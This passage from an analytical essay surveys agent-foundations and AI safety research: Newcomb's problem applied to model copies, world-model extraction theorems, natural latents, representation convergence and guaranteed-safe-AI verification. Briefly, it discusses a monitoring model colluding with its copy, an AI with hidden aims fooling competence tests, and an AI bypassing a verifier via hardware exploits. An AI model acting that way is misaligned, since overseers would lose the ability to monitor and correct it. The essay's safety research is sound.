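Two other responses question what the results mean. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies. Some kinds of variance are easy to remove. If variance makes up 80% of the squared error, averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance tenfold and leaves the bias unchanged, so variance then makes up about 29% of the remaining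 error. Averaging helps less with actions than with answers, because an agent that has already deleted a file cannot average over ten attempts.

The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the training objectives were not seriously wrong. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. People concerned about misaligned goals have this case in mind, and the experiments do not cover it.

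The two studies measure different things, so their findings on whether larger models are more coherent need not conflict. As language models grow, they may rank outcomes more consistently while their mistakes on long tasks become more random, much as a chess player can want to win every game and still blunder unpredictably. Neither study shows that a model's actions maximise expected utility, which is the assumption behind the shutdown theorems.

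### Newcomb's problem

Even for an agent with a utility function, decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the expected utility of a choice. Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Whichever the agent chooses, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given each choice, the expected winnings are

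one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory compares these two figures and recommends taking one box. It values an action by how good the world is likely to be, given that the agent takes it.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, and its action cannot change whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. If p is the probability that it does, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000p and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent should take both whatever p is.

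Functional decision theory, MIRI's proposal, also recommends taking one box. The predictor had to work out what the agent's decision procedure would do, so the procedure's output determines both the prediction and the choice.

The evidential and functional theories give different recommendations when a choice is only a symptom of something else. For example, a gene might cause both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. Functional decision theory permits smoking, because the gene does not run a copy of anyone's decision procedure.

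| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Keep $1, or give an exact copy $3 | Keep | Give | Give |
| Smoking, where a gene causes the disease | Smoke | Do not smoke | Smoke |

The middle case is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two causal reasoners get $1 each, and two evidential or functional reasoners get $3 each.

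Newcomb's problem can happen to software. Someone who has an AI's files can run it on the two-box question, see what it chooses, fill the box accordingly, and then run it again from the same starting point. This works for any program, whether it is a transformer or an architecture not yet invented. With the standard prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for taking one box to have the higher expected value, and anyone with records of a model's past behaviour could probably manage that.

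A copy of a model predicts it exactly only if both receive the same input and the same random numbers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model takes one box in 90% of runs, and the predictor tests it once with fresh random numbers. The opaque box is then full with a probability of 90%, whatever the model does in the real run. If the model knows this, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice gives no further evidence about what the opaque box contains. The chance that the box is full depends on the model's general tendency to take one box, which depends on how its developers trained it.

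Functional decision theory requires working out what would follow if a certain procedure gave a different output. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like working out what would follow if seven were not prime, and there is no accepted way to do it. There is also no rule for when two different programs count as running the same procedure. Two copies of one model clearly do, but a model and a slightly retrained version of it may or may not.

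In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of written questions about Newcomb-like problems to test language models. Some had uncontroversial answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and others were questions on which decision theorists disagree. Attitudes varied a great deal between models, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. Those models are now several generations old. The test also measured written answers, which the models could have picked up from philosophy papers in their training data. A model that endorses taking one box in an essay might still ignore its copies' choices when it works alongside them.

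How models act towards their copies matters for safety because developers sometimes use one copy of a model to check another's work. A model that reasoned evidentially might conclude that if it overlooks its copy's misconduct, the copy will probably do the same for it. A purely causal reasoner would see no such benefit. Decision theory is therefore relevant to AI, and its cases arise on any architecture, but identification remains its weak point.

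### A theorem that assumes only competence

Another approach is to assume that an agent succeeds at tasks, without assuming anything about how it chooses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and gives a procedure for extracting that model.

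Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current one. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent picks each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

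Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can question the agent can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Reducing this bound tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as deep.

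The extraction works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it, and the true probability is 0.35. The tester gives the agent this goal: "Either press the red button first and then have the door open at most r times in 20 pushes, or press the blue button first and then have it open more than r times." The agent's first action commits it to one option. When r is 6, the first option has a 42% chance of success and the second 58%, so a good agent presses blue. When r is 7, the first option has a 60% chance, so it presses red. The tester raises r from zero, sees the agent switch at 7, and estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35. An agent with a δ of 0.3 could switch one step early, which would give an estimate of 0.30.

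The depth condition is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence that the result holds when its assumptions are only approximately met, although the environment was tiny.

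Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail Research (Altair's agent foundations group), removes two of the conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). The agent no longer needs to see which state it is in, and it may choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. With a larger δ, it could choose between red and blue by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

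The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After the first action, the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door 20 times, without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

The theorem meets the four requirements better than most of the results so far. It covers any agent that is competent enough, however the agent works and whoever trained it. Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it does not assume consistent preferences. It also provides its own method of identification, which needs only the agent's choices and is the same for every architecture, whereas a probe has to be fitted to each network.

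It is more doubtful that this applies in practice, because the real world is not a short list of states with fixed probabilities. Even the test environment had 2,000 probabilities to estimate. A world described by 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states, too many to question an agent about each one, so a practical version would have to focus on a few important quantities.

The theorem also proves less than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues say that it does not establish how, or whether, the agent uses the model to plan. The bound is weak for rare events, including the rare disasters a safety engineer would want to know about. With the same δ and depth as before, the estimated probability of an event that happens once in a thousand times could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Still, an accurate model of common events would help people check an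 AI's plans in an environment they do not understand well.

The procedure cannot reveal an agent's goals, because it takes them as given. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal, whereas Richens and colleagues start from the goal and infer the agent's model of the world. Their method therefore requires an agent that really pursues whatever goal the tester sets. An AI with a hidden aim could deliberately choose the wrong action. It would then fail the competence condition, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything about the model the tester extracted.

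## Whether different architectures learn the same concepts

Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers an agent's model of the world as a table of probabilities, but people do not think in such tables. To understand an AI, they need its concepts to correspond to their own. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that very different learners of the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. If it is right, people could translate an AI's concepts into human ones whatever its architecture. This would also strengthen the case that methods developed on language models will work on other systems.

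In a 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated the claim that most minds learn similar concepts from the claim that these concepts consist of redundant information, carried by each of many separate parts of the world. They found that the theorems John Wentworth had proved by then did not establish the claim about minds, a gap that a theorem from 2025 partly fills. They also criticized this research for missing definitions, few experiments and an unclear route to alignment.

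### Natural latents

Two people can predict exactly the same observations but explain them with quite different hidden variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one person's hidden variables are guaranteed to translate into the other's.

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might describe two distant parts of a container of gas. Each model also contains a latent variable Λ, which nobody observes directly but which explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that, for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂:

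P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

The temperature of the gas very nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either part of the gas reveals the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one part from the molecules in the other.

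Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each one's latent satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. When there is no approximation error, the "if" half has a short proof:

1. For someone who knows Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
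2. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both are Alice's latent. Bob's model implies this as well, because it makes the same predictions as Alice's.
3. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary.
4. Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's.

For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of each latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

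The proof does not depend on how Alice or Bob computes anything. Alice could be a person, and Bob could be a transformer or a machine with some future design.

It also has a version for conditions that hold only approximately. Let H be the uncertainty that remains about a variable and I the mutual information, both in bits. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂).

This follows from splitting the uncertainty about Alice's latent into the part that X₁ would remove and the part it would not. The second part is at most H(Λ_A | X₁). The rest is information that X₁ shares with Alice's latent. Since X₂ also reveals that latent, up to an error of H(Λ_A | X₂), X₁ must share this information with X₂ as well. The translation error therefore shrinks to zero as the errors in the assumptions do, which inverse reinforcement learning failed to achieve.

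Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias, and once it is known, the two batches are independent. Alice's variable is whether heads won the first batch. The same side nearly always wins the second batch, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's variable. By the inequality, knowing the bias must leave at most 0.058 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.041. The translation works in only one direction, because knowing that heads won leaves a wide range of possible biases.

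### When the world contains a natural latent

Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of two fair coin flips, and one flip is the same in both. The shared flip is a natural latent because either observation reveals it and, once it is known, one private flip gives no information about the other. Bob might prefer a more complicated latent, such as the shared flip together with the private flip in X₁, but that latent still determines the shared flip.

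Now suppose instead that X₁ and X₂ are single fair bits that agree 90% of the time.

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ is 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.531 bits, but they have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of their values sometimes occur, so redundancy requires f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) to be equal. The latent would then be a constant, and mediation would fail because X₁ and X₂ would still depend on each other given the latent.

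Alice could use X₁ as her latent here, and Bob could use X₂. Their predictions would match perfectly, but each latent would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. A better architecture would not help, since neither has made a mistake. Whether a natural latent exists depends on the world as well as the learner.

Approximate natural latents can appear when there are many observations. Suppose the two bits are readings of a hidden switch, and each reading is right 94.7% of the time, which makes them agree 90% of the time. With nine readings on each side instead of one, the majority on either side is wrong about once in 23,000 times, so the position of the switch is very nearly a natural latent. Temperature is such a good approximate natural latent because even a small part of a gas contains an enormous number of molecules.

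### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Living in the same world is not enough to give them the same concepts. People lived among hot and cold gases for hundreds of thousands of years without a precise concept of temperature or entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, because those people could not have made a modern physicist's predictions about a gas. A far more capable AI would predict many things that people cannot, and the theorem would cover only the observations on which the AI and people agree. For the theorem to apply, they would also have to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.

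Small disagreements do not necessarily invalidate the result. If Alice is certain that two bits always match and Bob thinks they match 99.9% of the time, the inequality still applies with Bob's probabilities and gives an error of about 0.011 bits.

A more practical difficulty is that the theorem shows a translation exists without showing how to find it. Suppose Alice's latent were a very large prime number and Bob's were the product of that prime and a larger one. Bob's latent would determine Alice's, but computing Alice's from Bob's would require factoring a huge number. Wentworth and Lorell write that even two agents who want to communicate would have to work hard to discover which words refer to which natural latents. They call their conditions a first step.

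Wentworth tried and failed to build a product from his theory, and he is still looking for the next step after natural latents, which shows how large the gap between the theory and practice is. The theorem has a very wide scope but provides no method for identifying natural latents.

### Vision models and language models

The theorem does not establish that real networks learn natural latents, so researchers must test this by experiment. The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks approach one shared representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from images and others from text.

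Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and measured the fraction that the two models shared. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, score 0.135. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

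Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items instead of just the neighbours. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar every pair of items is in each model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such measures inflate the scores of large networks. Even two unrelated representations get a positive CKA score, which grows with the number of dimensions, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

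Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures. They repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffles and find the score τ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. A real score T becomes (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the shared-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, the models agreed more about which items are close together, but not about how close they are.

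*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each model, the researchers found the 1,023 links that connect all 1,024 items with the least total length, then counted how many links two models share. Across 204 pairs of models, this count closely tracked the shared-neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the models. When a link 10% longer in one model received 39% of full credit, average agreement fell to between 35% and 39% of its original value. With a standard ten times stricter, it fell to less than 6%.

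Their measure is less global than it sounds, though. The shortest connecting set always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links in the set join an item to its nearest neighbour. The agreement between the two scores is therefore not very surprising.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They argue that 1,024 pictures are too few to show fine distinctions. With so few, a picture may have the same neighbours in two models simply because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest match for a picture of a car may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored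 between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the test had not become impossible. The score for images and text also stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Richer descriptions closed only part of this gap. For photographs from the ImageNet collection, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Stronger language models did not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures, and agreement levelled off among recent models that do better on reasoning benchmarks. One result fits their account less well, because it shows that models do not simply agree on coarse distinctions and disagree on fine ones. When they compared how models rank the similarities between photographs, agreement between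 vision and language models within a single category was 77–85% of the level between two vision models, but only 51–58% over the whole collection.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used only 1,024 items, so its result probably describes coarse structure too. It is the most famous evidence for convergence, but it barely tests the effect of architecture in the strict sense, because all the models in its 204 pairs are transformers that differ mainly in their data and objectives.

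### Translation without a dictionary

A working translation method would be better evidence than a similarity score, because people could use it. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. The system, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

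Vec2vec's training relies on the shape of each model's collection of embeddings. It is trained to make converted embeddings statistically hard to tell apart from the target model's own, to return an embedding to where it started after converting it to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings. Jha and colleagues trained it on a million passages from each model, with no passage in common. They then converted embeddings of new passages and checked whether each result was closest to the target model's embedding of the same passage, among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different base networks, the closest candidate was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, but almost never without conversion.

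The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the same kinds of pairs scored between 1% and 60%. Pairs that included CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, scored between 0% and 72%. The method also needs plenty of data. One pair's accuracy fell from 92% to 1% when vec2vec had only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models.

Jha and colleagues supply, for text embeddings, the method of identification that the natural latents theorem lacks. But every model they tested is a transformer, and their hypothesis is explicitly about networks with the same objective and kind of data. Matching two models' embeddings of a passage also does not show which concept either model used.

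### Transformers and recurrent networks

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Mamba is a language model that, like a recurrent network, compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary.

The researchers split the internal activity of Pythia and Mamba into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe the activity using only a few features at a time. Then they ran a million tokens (words or pieces of words) through both models and found the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature.

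| What they compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

The change of architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than a different random start did. This may slightly understate the effect, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. Each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match, which made a good match by luck more likely.

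The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex ideas typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models also use a similar method to predict "B" when a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, although Mamba stores the information about a word one position later. Wang and colleagues report that their results for RWKV, which also keeps a running summary, support the same conclusions.

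More recently, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. This number is much more dramatic, but it deserves little weight. They count two features as aligned if both are active in more than 35% of the places where either is. They chose this threshold after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41, so even the best pair overlapped in less than half of those places. They also did not measure what score unrelated features would get.

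### Beliefs about a known process

Nobody knows the right set of concepts for English text, so two language models could learn the same wrong concepts. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the data themselves. They trained a small transformer on the output of a random process that emits an A, B or C as it moves between three hidden states. The network receives only the letters.

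An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. If η is its current list of probabilities, then after the letter x the new list is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / s,

where each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. The number s is the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Three such probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and for this process the points that an ideal predictor visits form a fractal.

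Shai and colleagues fitted a single linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to these probabilities, and it reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which inputs, the pattern disappeared. In another process, different beliefs sometimes imply the same prediction for the next letter but not for later ones. The network represented these beliefs differently, although it was trained only to predict the next letter.

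Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) repeated the test with transformers and three kinds of recurrent network in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. The internal geometry was much the same across architectures. For transformers and LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design, the similarities between beliefs matched the ideal ones with an R² of 0.99 or more. Untrained networks matched them poorly. Two of the processes have no exact description with a finite number of ordinary hidden states, but have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory or its generalisations. Although the networks are ordinary software, their activity fitted these compact descriptions much better than it fitted ordinary approximations.

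Different architectures reach these beliefs in different ways. Ideal updating processes letters one at a time, whereas attention, the transformer's mechanism for using information from earlier positions, processes them in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that transformers therefore depart from ideal updating at intermediate steps, in ways that theory can predict. A researcher who knew only the ideal beliefs would know what to look for at the end of the computation but could misread the earlier steps.

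This is the clearest evidence that different architectures can arrive at the same representation, but the natural latents theorem does not explain why they do. Given an observer's beliefs about the hidden state, the past and future are independent, so those beliefs satisfy the theorem's mediation condition. They fail its redundancy condition because the future alone is usually not enough to work out exactly what the observer believed beforehand. The networks must agree for some other reason, perhaps because of how they learned.

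### How much their shared training explains

None of these experiments changes everything at once.

| Comparison | Network design | Training data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and captions | All transformers | Mostly different | Mostly different |
| Text embeddings | All transformers | Different collections of text | Similar |
| Features of language models | Transformer and Mamba | Same | Same |
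| Beliefs about a known process | Transformers and recurrent networks | Same | Same |

None of the experiments in the table varied both the architecture and the data, and those that compared architectures also kept the objective the same. Every network in the table learned by gradient descent. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a recurrent network would learn many of the same concepts as a transformer if everything else stayed the same. They are much weaker evidence that a system would learn those concepts from different observations and by a different method.

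Gradient descent could matter because it tends to find some solutions rather than others that predict equally well. A programmer could write a program that predicts the three-state process perfectly by storing every letter it has seen and recalculating its beliefs from scratch each time. The program would pass every behavioural test, but no linear map from the stored letters would reproduce the fractal, so the researchers' method would fail to find the beliefs in the program's storage.

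Agreement between language models and people has a similar problem, because the models could pick up human concepts from human writing even if the structure of the world does not lead learners to those concepts. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were absent from human games, and grandmasters improved at chess puzzles after studying examples of them. So a learner without human data can share many human concepts and also have others. But AlphaZero, like language models, is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and chess is much simpler than the real world.

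A stronger test would use a process with a known natural latent and learners with as little in common as possible, such as a transformer, a network that evolved by random variation, and a search over short programs. Researchers would first predict which variable all the learners should contain. They should also include a process without a natural latent, like the two bits that agree 90% of the time, to see whether the learners' concepts differ. If the concepts still matched, something other than natural latents would have to be the cause.

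### The concepts that alignment needs

Even if all learners share the concepts of a tree and of temperature, they might not share the concepts that alignment depends on, such as honesty, harm, consent, and what people would want if they understood the consequences. Wentworth and Lorell give some reason for optimism. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already had a short list of things a word might mean. But this is evidence about humans, who have similar brains and upbringings.

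A moral concept can be a natural latent only if separate parts of the world each reveal it. The ordinary meaning of "harm" may qualify, because many books, laws and conversations each provide enough examples to recover it. Moral concepts may not meet this condition in hard cases. For example, if two careful people agree 90% of the time about whether an arrangement is fair, their judgements are like the two bits that have no exact natural latent. Asking more people would give a clear majority view, but that might not be what anyone meant by fairness.

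Differences between an AI's concepts and a person's are a problem because of Goodhart's law. The two could classify every familiar example of harm in the same way but disagree about the strange cases that a powerful optimiser would discover. The experiments are not reassuring, since simple features match best across architectures, and vision and language models agree much less about which items are closest when there are millions to choose from.

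Different architectures may also converge on several related concepts when only one is the intended goal. For example, knowing both what is good for a patient and what the patient will say is good helps predict the world, so a capable learner would probably have both concepts. The theorem does not determine which one becomes the AI's goal. An AI could also understand honesty well without valuing it, as a successful swindler does.

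How precise the agreement has to be depends on its use. Checking an AI's plan for weapons, money or threats to people may require only that the AI share broad categories, but writing "do no harm" into the AI as its goal requires the boundary of the concept to be in the right place. So far, neither the theorem nor the experiments show that it would be.

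## Whether formal guarantees depend on how the system is built

Some formal guarantees concern only an AI's outputs. For example, a developer may be able to prove that a particular action the AI proposes is harmless, even without being able to tell whether the AI has the right concept of harm. Other guarantees are proved by tracing the AI's internal computation.

### Proofs about the network and proofs about its output

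Suppose one unit of a network computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between 0 and 2. A verification program can calculate such ranges layer by layer, and may end up proving that a steering network never turns the wheel too far. But the program needs a rule for every kind of layer, so a design with new kinds of layers needs new rules. The ranges also tend to widen with each layer, so the method often proves nothing about large networks.

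Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes another approach. An automated tool studied a network that had learned to add, and wrote the network's algorithm as Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. The proof covers ordinary code, but extracting that code depends on the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. ARC's work on mechanistic explanations also starts from a network's internals, but ARC aims for estimates instead of proofs.

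A proof about an AI's outputs doesn't depend on how the AI is built. If an AI translates a program from C into Rust, someone can try to prove that both programs give the same result on every permitted input. That proof is only about the two programs, so it would be equally good if a person had written the translation.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from programs to actions in the world. Its approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically what each action might lead to, with a safety specification, which sets out which outcomes are acceptable and how likely unacceptable ones are allowed to be. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

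Suppose an AI drives a cart around a warehouse. The specification requires the probability of the moving cart hitting someone to be at most one in a million per action. The cart travels at up to 1 metre per second and stops within half a second. Nobody can predict where workers will walk, so the world model lets them go in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. (Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities.) While the cart is stopping, it can move at most 0.5 metres and a worker can move at most 1 metre, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 1.5 metres. The remaining risk is that the sensors miss somebody, which has a probability of at most one in a million in the model.

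The check on a single action then goes as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action a, such as driving to the next shelf. It attaches a certificate, in this case a proof that the cart will start braking before any worker it detects comes within 1.5 metres.
2. The verifier takes the current state of the warehouse, s, and looks up m(s, a), the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the world model allows.
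3. It checks that the certificate proves P(collision) ≤ 10⁻⁶ for every distribution P in that set.
4. If the proof is valid, the cart carries out the action. Otherwise a simple backup controller stops the cart.

These steps don't refer to the AI's weights, training or goals. The cart moves the same way regardless of who chose the route, so a valid proof about the route holds whether a transformer, a human driver or a hostile superintelligence chose it. Finding a proof might take a very capable AI, but checking one is mechanical and can be done in a few hundred lines of code. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the verifier can block any action that comes without a proof.

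Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call their approach "agnostic" about how developers produced the AI. The approach is fully agnostic only when the verifier checks each output as the AI produces it. Their definition also allows a proof in advance that the AI's whole way of choosing actions is safe. If a neural network chooses the actions, proving this usually means analysing the network, so its design matters.

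In the warehouse example, all the assumptions are now in the world model and the specification. The guarantee fails if a worker runs, if the brakes are worn, or if the cart knocks a shelf onto somebody and the specification mentions only the cart. The model must also include every way the AI can affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. An AI that could do this could act without submitting its actions to the verifier.

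### How small risks add up

If each of n independent actions has a probability of at most p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million actions at one in a million each, this is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

A hundred carts that each act once every ten seconds take a million actions in about 28 hours. If each action's risk of failure is bounded at one in a million, and the failures can depend on one another in any way, the bounds add up to 1 and so don't limit the total risk. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a bound of about one in a hundred million per action.

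Errors in the world model add to this risk. Let ε be the probability that the model is wrong about an action. If every such error could cause a failure, the real bound is p + ε. With p at one in a million and ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 0.001001, and a flawless proof with p = 0 would lower it only to 0.001. For a sequence of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that a system that provably meets its specification in the model will also meet it in reality. With the same ε, this lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps.

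Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes the AI runs into the model's errors at random. A capable AI searches for plans that score well. If the model is wrong about one plan in a million, a search through a billion plans will turn up about a thousand that it is wrong about, and some of those will score well because of the error. The chance that the model is wrong about the plan the AI proposes may then be much higher than one in a million. This is Goodhart's law applied to the world model. So ε depends on how hard the AI searches and what it is looking for, but not on its architecture. The best protection is a model that deliberately allows for too many possibilities, like the one that lets workers walk anywhere.

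### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon be able to describe the threats people worry about most in the way engineers can describe how a cart brakes.

Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that design flaws in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or a defective transistor in the rover's computer. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

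Formal guarantees are much harder to get in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that could verify, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would take a simulation of the whole body over years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs starting data, and Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map one millionth of a human brain, which implies 1.4 million petabytes for a whole one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

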